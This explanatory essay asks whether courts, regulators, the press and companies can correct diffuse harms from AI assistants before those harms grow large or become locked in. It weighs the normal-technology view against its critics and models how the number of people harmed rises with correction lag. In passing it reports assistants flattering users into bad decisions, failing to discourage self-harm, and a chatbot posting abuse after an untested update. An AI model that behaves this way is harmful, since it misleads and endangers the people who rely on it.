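# Whether Ordinary Institutions Can Correct Diffuse Harms from AI in Time

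## Diffuse harms and how societies correct them

A diffuse harm is small or rare for each person, affects a large population, takes time to show, and is hard to trace to one source. With smoking, for example, one cigarette does no visible damage, the illness comes decades later, and a single smoker can seldom prove that tobacco caused it. Societies correct these harms through ordinary institutions, such as universities, newspapers, courts, regulators and competing companies. The same institutions now have to deal with harms from artificial intelligence (AI), including those from AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether the institutions will do so soon enough.

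In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list many possible harms from AI. These include entrenched discrimination, worse working conditions, the erosion of social trust, a polluted supply of information and the decline of the free press. Such harms build up over time and across many AI systems.

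### What makes a harm diffuse

A plane crash has none of the features of a diffuse harm. Hundreds of people can die at once in one place, reporters arrive the same day, the airline is known, and investigators can usually identify the part or decision that failed. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, the harm is fairly easy to attribute to the product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Harms from social media are extremely hard to attribute, and the research remains inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so only some harms from AI are diffuse. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, for example, is much closer to a plane crash.

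Small harms and rare harms escape notice for different reasons. If a million people each overpay by ten dollars, they lose ten million dollars in total, but no one loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Someone who suffers a rare but serious injury has good reason to complain, but seldom meets anyone else with the same complaint.

Harms that develop slowly are also harder to correct because records of harm mostly cover events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the two public databases of AI failures it used define an incident as a single event, and one of them also requires the event to be "sudden". A gradual loss of critical thinking fits neither definition. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, probably undercounts dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion by them, because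 these rarely produce anything that a newspaper or a court would report.

Diffuse harms are hard to trace because they usually have other possible causes. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy, but a man who puts his savings into a bad business after an assistant praises the plan might have done so anyway. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes a harder case, in which a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The harm stops, but nobody has corrected it, and the next model could easily do the same.

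### One user in 10,000

A harm can go unnoticed and still affect many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If an assistant with that many users seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, a rate assumed here for easy arithmetic, it would harm 120,000 people, enough to fill 600 airliners with 200 seats each.

Few users would know a victim. If the harm strikes one user in 10,000 at random, someone who knows 150 other users has about a 1.5 per cent chance of knowing a victim (1 − 0.9999^150 ≈ 0.015). A family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would have an average of 0.2 victims among them, and about four in five such doctors would have none.

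The harm might not show up in national statistics either. If the same misfortune happens to one user in 100 for unrelated reasons, 12 million users would suffer it anyway, and the assistant would raise the number to 12.12 million. A one per cent rise can easily go unnoticed among ordinary year-to-year fluctuations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports real figures of a similar order. It estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users (7 in 10,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning, and 0.15 per cent, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people who are already unwell also use assistants.

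OpenAI adds that such figures are unreliable because the cases are rare, and compares the problem to testing 10,000 people for a disease that only one of them has. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy would flag the one sick person and about 100 healthy ones.

### The correction cycle

Correcting a diffuse harm usually takes four steps, which make up the correction cycle. People have to notice the harm, trace its cause, decide to act, and repair the product or practice. The correction lag is the time from when the harm begins until it is substantially reduced.

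Researchers and journalists are usually the ones who notice diffuse harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe what must happen before a harm reaches a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Losses multiply across these six steps. If half of the remaining cases got through each step, one in 64 would reach the database.

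They also tried to measure the gap for conversations in which US users came to an AI system for support and it encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. After they removed duplicates and general commentary, a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held three such cases for 2025, involving four people. They estimated from usage figures and OpenAI's published rates that there were about 4 million such conversations.

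The comparison overstates the gap, since a poor reply is not an injury. The estimate also uses failure rates from conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, and OpenAI warns that those rates do not represent ordinary traffic. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would be 40,000 conversations, compared with four recorded people.

An epidemiologist can show that a product raises the rate of an illness in a population without being able to tell which patients became ill because of it, but a court has to decide whether the product harmed the person who is suing. Both tasks may be harder for AI than they were for tobacco. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the causal role of AI as often "indirect, diffuse and unpredictable", far more so than that of smoking, where the mechanism is simpler and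 better understood.

To correct a diffuse harm, a legislature can pass a statute, a regulator can impose a rule or a fine, and a jury can award damages large enough to change how a company behaves. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, counts a response as substantive when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not qualify. Even good evidence may not bring a decision quickly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

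Companies usually make the repairs, and they can fix software quickly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance by 65 to 80 per cent, compared with a model it had released in mid-August. But OpenAI was assessing its own work, and nothing obliges a company to look for such problems. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society and so have limited incentive to adopt adequate safeguards.

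Real cases do not always follow this order. A company may find and fix a fault before any outsider notices it, and a jury may decide while scientists still disagree. Bernardi and colleagues divide the process differently, into assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Their scheme is a loop, because a failed response leads to a new assessment. It also starts earlier than the correction cycle, with forecasts of harms that have not yet happened.

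The self-harm estimates show why deciding when the correction lag ends takes some care. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which US users sought support tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate fell from 60 per cent to about a third, but the number of failures grew by two thirds. Correction was therefore well under way if measured by the rate, but had not begun if measured by the total. The total is the better guide to how much damage a slow correction allows, so a harm counts here as substantially reduced only when many fewer people suffer it.

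### Acting before the harm and after it

Institutions can also act before anyone gets hurt, for example with a safety test before a product goes on sale. Lawyers call such measures ex ante and call measures that follow the harm, such as lawsuits, ex post. Fear of a lawsuit can still make a company careful in advance.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. These considerations conflict for diffuse harms from AI. Victims who cannot identify the cause of their loss will not sue, which favours regulation. But developers generally know more about their own systems than a regulator does, which favours liability.

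Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ex ante measures suit AI, because it is hard to know the risks before a company makes an AI capability available to users. They also see limits to liability, including uncertainty about what caused a harm. They prefer that societies build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm, adapt and recover, before the harm occurs. Ways to do this include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures and legal protection for whistleblowers. It is unclear how much resilience societies have, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build it as uneven and largely untested.

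Any approach that waits for evidence of harm runs into the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to fall behind technological change. A legislature may spend several years on a statute while companies release several generations of the product it covers. But a regulator who acts early may regulate the wrong thing. Liu explains this risk through the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, and harder to control once they are visible and the technology is deeply embedded.

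### What "in time" means

Correction comes in time if it comes before the harm is very large or irreversible. The harm grows with the correction lag. If the assistant in the example harmed 120,000 new people every year, each further year of lag would add 120,000 people to the total.

A death is irreversible, but a society can still prevent more deaths from the same cause. It loses that ability through lock-in, when a harmful arrangement becomes too costly or too entrenched to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes lock-in more to sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together than to a product's technical merits. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one AI tool, and no longer employs the staff who did the work before, cannot easily go back if the tool turns out to introduce errors.

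Beliefs can also lock in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and gives a mathematical model of people and AI systems that learn from one another. In the model, N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the human and AI agents trust each other. The critical threshold is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. When the expression equalled 0.9, the group's beliefs converged on the truth; at 1.1, every run settled on a falsehood. Larger groups reach the threshold with less trust; with 101 agents, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough. The model shows that mutual deference alone can be enough to entrench an error, but its agents are idealised, and the simulations don't indicate how near real users are to the threshold.

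A harm can be very large and still reversible. Suppose an assistant steers each of 1.2 billion users towards a slightly overpriced product, and each loses five dollars. The losses total six billion dollars, but the developer can change the assistant within days and a court can order refunds. Now suppose a town's only newspaper closes because its readers have begun to get their news from an assistant. Few people suffer, but the reporters move away, and improving the assistant later will not reopen the paper. A five-year delay in correction would be expensive for the overcharged users, but too long to save the newspaper. Bernardi and colleagues worry that some harms may do permanent damage if they go unchecked even temporarily, and that a society may find the unrest that follows mass job losses harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

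### The dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that societies should understand and govern AI as they did earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They argue that deploying a technology may take a day, but diffusion, in which people and organisations take it up and change how they work, takes decades, and this gives institutions time to adapt. Their opponents reply that AI spreads and persuades too fast, and that a harm can reach hundreds of millions of people, or become entrenched, before the correction cycle is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule this out. They accept that regulation would be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene in time, and they name the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key figure to watch. Much therefore depends on whether diffuse harms arrive at the speed of deployment or diffusion, and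 on how long the correction cycle takes.

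## The case that existing institutions will cope

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* to oppose the idea that AI will soon become superintelligent and that only drastic measures can contain it. They present a worldview and offer no formal proof, but the part about institutions comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI does its harm when companies deploy it and people use it. A capability that stays in a laboratory harms almost nobody.
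2. A long chain of steps separates a new capability from a large effect on society. Developers have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change.
3. Each step gives somebody, such as a developer, an employer or a regulator, a chance to prevent or limit the harm.
4. Existing law already covers most high-risk sectors, whether or not anyone uses AI in them, and legislators can extend it to new dangers.
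5. Regulation has corrected similar failings in earlier industries.

Therefore societies can adapt to AI through the kinds of institution they already have.

### The evidence for the argument

The history of electricity supports the idea of a long chain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

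They see the same slowness in AI. With colleagues, they listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, for example in insurance or in assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is safety, since it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail.

Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that appears only once the doctor suspects an infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and sent doctors a flood of false alerts. The example also weakens the argument somewhat, because hospitals were already using the tool widely when researchers published those failures in 2021.

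Narayanan and Kapoor point to existing regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Lawmakers can also respond to new dangers. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, the authorities introduced curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers.

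Their historical cases are American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. Companies did this because other people bore the cost, and they stopped once regulation made them bear it themselves. In most of these industries, people died in fires, explosions and crashes, which were easy to notice. Tainted meat is closer to a diffuse harm, since someone who falls ill may not know which meal caused it.

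### Where diffuse harms fit

Narayanan and Kapoor call diffuse harms extremely serious, though they think them unlikely to threaten human existence. Besides the harms already mentioned, they list heavy job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are "far more important than the catastrophic ones", because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and exploitation.

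The premise that the law already covers the uses that matter fits diffuse harms badly. Narayanan and Kapoor judge a use by how much depends on it, and a lot depends on a medical diagnosis or an insurance decision. With a diffuse harm, very little depends on any single use. No regulator would treat one flattering reply about a business plan as high-risk, even if an assistant gives millions of such replies a day.

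The long chain of steps between the release of an AI tool and its effects gives more protection against harms that depend on organisations, such as discrimination by employers who have handed hiring over to AI, than against harms to people who use AI directly. A hospital has to buy an AI tool, test it and train its staff before the tool changes how patients are treated, but someone who wants advice from a chatbot only has to open an app. An assistant can therefore mislead an ordinary user without any slow organisational adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point about criminals in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noting that attackers can do harm without it.

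People who expect existing institutions to cope themselves cite social media as a case where institutions failed. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social problems. Competition made matters worse, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. Market forces did not align the companies' revenues with the public good, and regulators were slow to act.

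Narayanan and Kapoor use the self-driving car companies Waymo and Cruise to show that transport went better. They explain the difference by the difficulty of attribution and by the century or more that societies have had to develop safety standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. This is limited reassurance about AI in general, because a self-driving car benefits from a century of rules and expectations about cars, while an AI companion starts roughly where cars did.

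They conclude that governments should gather evidence early and require transparency in new AI-driven sectors. They also concede that regulation is already too slow, even if AI adoption never speeds up.

### The resilience strategy

The strategy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend draws on Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse its risks or take precautions beforehand, or they can rely on liability or resilience afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience combines action before and after a harm, and they sort the measures into four groups:

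- protecting the foundations of democracy, including the free press and fair labour markets;
- building knowledge and competence, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government;
- limiting damage whatever AI turns out to be, through the warning, reporting and whistleblower measures already mentioned and legal protection for researchers;
- spreading power, through competition, openly released models and several regulators in place of one.

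They recommend the first three groups regardless of how AI develops. Spreading power is more controversial, because it would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

For diffuse harms, most of these measures help with the early part of the correction cycle. Compulsory reporting helps people notice a harm, and research and transparency help them trace its cause. Far fewer of the measures would make a company change its product once the cause is clear.

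The strategy also depends on institutions that AI may weaken. Journalists help societies notice diffuse harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor list the decline of the free press as a risk. They suggest that governments fund journalism through taxes on AI companies, and that regulators oversee compulsory negotiations between those companies and publishers. Both measures would have to come before many newspapers close.

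### How the argument has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admitted that they had presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophes and should have been clearer that it also has an important role in dealing with "more diffuse risks". They wrote that the harmful effects of sycophantic chatbots, including what people call "AI psychosis", had surprised most observers, while AI had not manipulated elections in the way many had predicted. They called the social effects of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess".

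People who expect existing institutions to cope acknowledge that AI is a more serious challenge because its harms can be hard to foresee. A legislature cannot easily write a rule against a harm that nobody has foreseen, so much more depends on how quickly people notice the harm and respond.

Kapoor and Narayanan were less confident about that response in their May 2026 essay. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They replied that resilience would work better and needs only normal policymaking, but added that "we are not great at normal policymaking". Resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and share information, and decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have weakened the US government's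 ability to do this. They called the government's record on resilience underwhelming and had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

They define extraordinary measures as those that restrict activity because of harms that are only anticipated, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass ordinary lawmaking, though a measure need not do all three. Thompson's main worries were cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the culprit is someone who misuses the product. Diffuse harms often come from the product itself. If a company's assistant flatters users into bad decisions and researchers have documented the damage, a statute requiring the company to fix the assistant would have none of the three features. The case against extraordinary measures is therefore no reason to go easy on companies whose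 own products cause diffuse harm.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were asking for more institutional change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe institutions as an important source of stability that also "need serious reforms", and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They criticise people who treat existing organisations and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. They also announce a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

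In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions". The STABL announcement opens with the claim that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible because the first is about controlling AI and the second is about adapting society to it. But anyone who cites Narayanan and Kapoor to show that institutions will be fine as they are is misreading them.

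### Prediction or prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI is normal technology" a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. They predict that large effects will take decades and say people should use that time to shape the outcome.

They do predict that market forces will lead companies to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They make no similar prediction about inequality or the decline of the press. Their argument supports the claim that societies can adapt, but to show that societies will adapt, they would also need to show that institutions will use the time available. Their own accounts of social media and the US government are evidence against that.

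Poor institutional performance would not refute their view, because they could reply that governments had not followed their prescription. They have said what would refute it in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), an essay written with members of the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The essay defines "strong AGI" roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. According to the essay, if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

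In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An impressive new model would not change their minds, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly.

All these tests concern what AI can do, not whether societies correct its harms. A chatbot could harm millions of people for ten years without failing any of these tests. Testing the claim about institutions would require a prediction that names a harm and a deadline, for example that some documented injury to users will fall by half within five years of the first good evidence. Neither the original essay nor the guide contains a test like that.

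The joint essay also narrows the disagreement between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and both want transparency, independent audits and more technical expertise in government. The diffuse harms of today's assistants therefore fall in a period that both sides consider normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of these harms does not depend on their view of superintelligence, and someone could accept that view and still doubt that institutions will act in time.

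### The forecasting prediction

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions is easier to check. In April 2025, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. (They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.) They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. This matters for institutions because people who can roughly keep up with AI using ordinary tools are more likely to stay in control of it.

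Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score is zero if the teams do equally well and negative if the professionals win. The bots scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' summer lead was far too small to rule out luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about 94 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

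Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots compete individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the summer standings on 20 August, while the contest was still running. Bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth, and humans were second and third. The autumn cup has no final results yet, since it is due to close on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

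The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) similarly finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them.

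The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. A bot leading an open contest does not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly comparing AI with trained teams, and the bots have only drawn level with those. Their explanation is still unproven. The bots should stop improving at about the human level if people are already close to the limit, and pull clearly ahead if people are not. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to tell which is happening.

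Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, including AI, and not because of their biology, so better AI will often make human forecasters better too. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because it is unclear what a tie shows if the human team relies on AI for most of its work.

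If the bots do outperform people, Narayanan and Kapoor will have less reason to expect people to keep up with AI, but their points about deployment and regulation will be unaffected.

### AI as a social technology

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly treat AI as a tool and institutions as the means of controlling it. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), put AI in the same category as the institutions. They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, and their older examples include markets, bureaucracies and democracy. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, connects its users with the people who wrote its training text, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine.

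Farrell, Shalizi and two colleagues compare large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that these institutions all rely on summaries that are useful but incomplete, such as prices, election results and gross domestic product. A harm that affects each person only slightly may barely change any of these summaries, which helps to explain why institutions miss diffuse harms. Farrell and Shalizi have worked out the comparison in detail only for bureaucracy, as Farrell explains in a post with the same title as the paper.

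Farrell and Shalizi agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can predict AI's social consequences, and recommend studying those consequences as they happen. But Farrell interprets slow diffusion differently. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he argues that powerful technologies spread slowly because they require profound social and economic changes, and people struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. If he is right, slow diffusion gives everyone more time, including the companies that profit from a harmful arrangement and want to keep it.

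## The case that correction will come too late

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Scott Alexander and others. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and they call this their biggest disagreement with the normal-technology view. They also argue, independently of that forecast, that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads.

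### Individuals who do not wait for institutions

Professionals can use AI without waiting for their employers to go through the slow process of buying tools and training staff. A doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says the figure feels right. They also cite a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year.

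Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that deployment is not the same as diffusion. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think this use is sensible, because even an unreliable AI can catch errors. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot.

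Both figures could be right, since "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions on a diagnosis. Neither measures how often the advice left a patient worse off. But the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor list apply to doctors and do little for a patient who skips the doctor. Alexander and his colleagues quote a popular Reddit post calling ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor".

Their most vivid example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 X released an untested update, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, and Alexander and his colleagues say that millions of people went on relying on it for facts. The episode shows how little a company may check before it deploys a change. It is weaker evidence about whether correction comes in time, because the failure was so obvious that X had to react. A chatbot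 that gave the same millions of people slightly slanted answers might go on doing so for years.

Alexander and his colleagues also list climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as problems that earlier generations allowed to grow. These examples support the prediction that correction will come late, but not the explanation that technology moves too fast, because institutions fell behind even though all four problems built up over decades.

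### Small harms that add up

Most writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable decline, imagines a sudden event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do permanent damage.

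Kasirzadeh's argument depends on harms interacting, because many harms alone would not amount to a catastrophe. It draws on systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to others, how feedback amplifies it, and how the whole network can change abruptly once it crosses a threshold. In one feedback loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

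Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage.

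The scenario is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh assigns it no probability and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so it shows only that such a path is conceivable. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their priorities roughly match the accumulative view, with two differences. They worry about "the current path of capitalism", whereas Kasirzadeh still relies heavily on attackers such as cybercriminals. They also think diffuse harms are unlikely to threaten human existence.

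Those who claim that diffuse harms from AI could end civilisation give little argument for it, but whether institutions correct the harms in time does not depend on that claim. Timely correction depends more on whether accumulated damage, such as the closure of newspapers, makes institutions slower to correct the next harm.

### How harm grows with the lag

The argument about speed is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a product has N₀ users when it begins to cause a harm, and the number of users doubles every d years. After t years it has N₀ · 2^(t/d) users. If correction comes after a lag of L years and stops the harm completely, the number of users at that moment is

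N₀ · 2^(L/d).

The total exposure is the sum of all the use up to then, measured in person-years (one person using the product for one year). Integrating the number of users from 0 to L gives

N₀ · (d / ln 2) · (2^(L/d) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Multiplying this by h, the share of users harmed each year, gives the number of people harmed, provided that the harm does not strike the same person twice.

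Suppose an AI product has 100 million users, doubles that number every year and harms 1 in 1,000 users a year. That growth rate is plausible. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million to 200 million users in a year, which they cite as a sign of slowing. A one-year lag in correction would produce 144 million person-years of exposure and harm about 144,000 people. A three-year lag would harm about 1 million, seven times as many.

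The third year accounts for about 577,000 of those people, more than half. Correction after two years would have limited the total to 433,000. When a harm grows exponentially, the last stretch of waiting for certainty adds the most harm. Alexander and his colleagues make a related point about Covid-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, with "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes unlikely.

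Fast growth in users does much less damage when correction is quick. If the number of users stayed constant, 100,000 people would suffer the harm each year. If it doubled every year, a one-year delay in correction would harm only 44 per cent more people than it would without growth, but a three-year delay would harm 1 million instead of 300,000. If it doubled every two years, a three-year delay would harm about 528,000.

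### Once use levels off

No product can keep doubling its users every year. After ten years, the one in the example would have 102 billion, many times the world's population. Suppose instead that use levels off at 800 million, which it reaches after three years.

| Correction lag | Users at correction, no limit | People harmed, no limit | People harmed, limit of 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
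| 1 year | 200 million | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| 2 years | 400 million | 433,000 | 433,000 |
| 3 years | 800 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 5 years | 3.2 billion | 4.5 million | 2.6 million |
| 10 years | 102 billion | 148 million | 6.6 million |

From the third year on, every additional year adds 800,000 people, so for a lag of L years, where L is more than three, the total is 800,000 × (L − 1.74). The 1.74 is subtracted because the product gained its users gradually instead of having 800 million from the beginning. This reduction is small for a lag of 20 years, so the harm is roughly proportional to the lag.

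Saturation therefore weakens the argument from runaway growth, but it also weakens the reassurance that diffusion is slow, because slow diffusion gives institutions time only until a product is widely adopted. A company can introduce a fault by updating an assistant that already has 800 million users, without anyone having to adopt anything. A three-year lag then harms 2.4 million people, compared with 1 million for a growing product. Liu expects something similar with robots. Factories and warehouses may take them up slowly because they have to buy, certify and install them, but once many robots share the same underlying model, a software update can spread faster than each sector's institutions can adjust.

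### Harm that nobody can undo

Some victims never recover, even after the correction. If a tenth of victims are permanently harmed, the three-year lag in the example leaves about 101,000 people with lasting damage, and the ten-year lag with a limit on users leaves about 660,000. The permanent share probably rises with the lag, since a bad financial decision is easier to reverse after a month than after ten years.

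Lock-in would make the harm larger than this estimate. If a harmful arrangement becomes irreversible after four years and institutions need five years to correct it, the harm continues past the five-year total of 2.6 million people, at 800,000 a year, for as long as the arrangement survives. If the institutions had been fourteen months faster, they would have stopped it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study regulation under an extreme form of irreversibility, in which a company can expand a technology or hold it steady but never scale it back. People learn about the technology's dangers both by doing, because more use produces more evidence, and by waiting, because some side effects appear only with time. Earlier models usually included only one kind of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, considered only waiting, and Gans considered only doing.

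Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself and makes that the limit. A company that goes slower does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, and its caution also protects everyone else. In the exposure model, a speed limit amounts to a longer doubling time. Lengthening it from one year to two would nearly halve the toll of a three-year lag.

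The proof assumes that the company cares less about harm than the public does, but still loses when the technology turns out to be bad. This fits a product whose failures eventually hurt its maker, but not an assistant that keeps its users by flattering them, because the company may profit from the behaviour that does the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that companies do scale software back, sometimes within days, so the effects on people and institutions are harder to reverse than the product itself.

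### When the model disappears before the evidence arrives

Suppose that researchers need two years to show that a model harms its users, and that its developer replaces the model every year. By the time the study appears, the model is no longer in use. If its successor has the same fault, the company can reply that the study concerns an old product, and the researchers have to start again. A regulator that accepted only evidence about the current model would never act. If the successor has a different fault, the old fault disappears without anyone having corrected it, but users are still harmed. If each year's fault harms one user in a thousand, an assistant with 800 million users harms 800,000 people a year.

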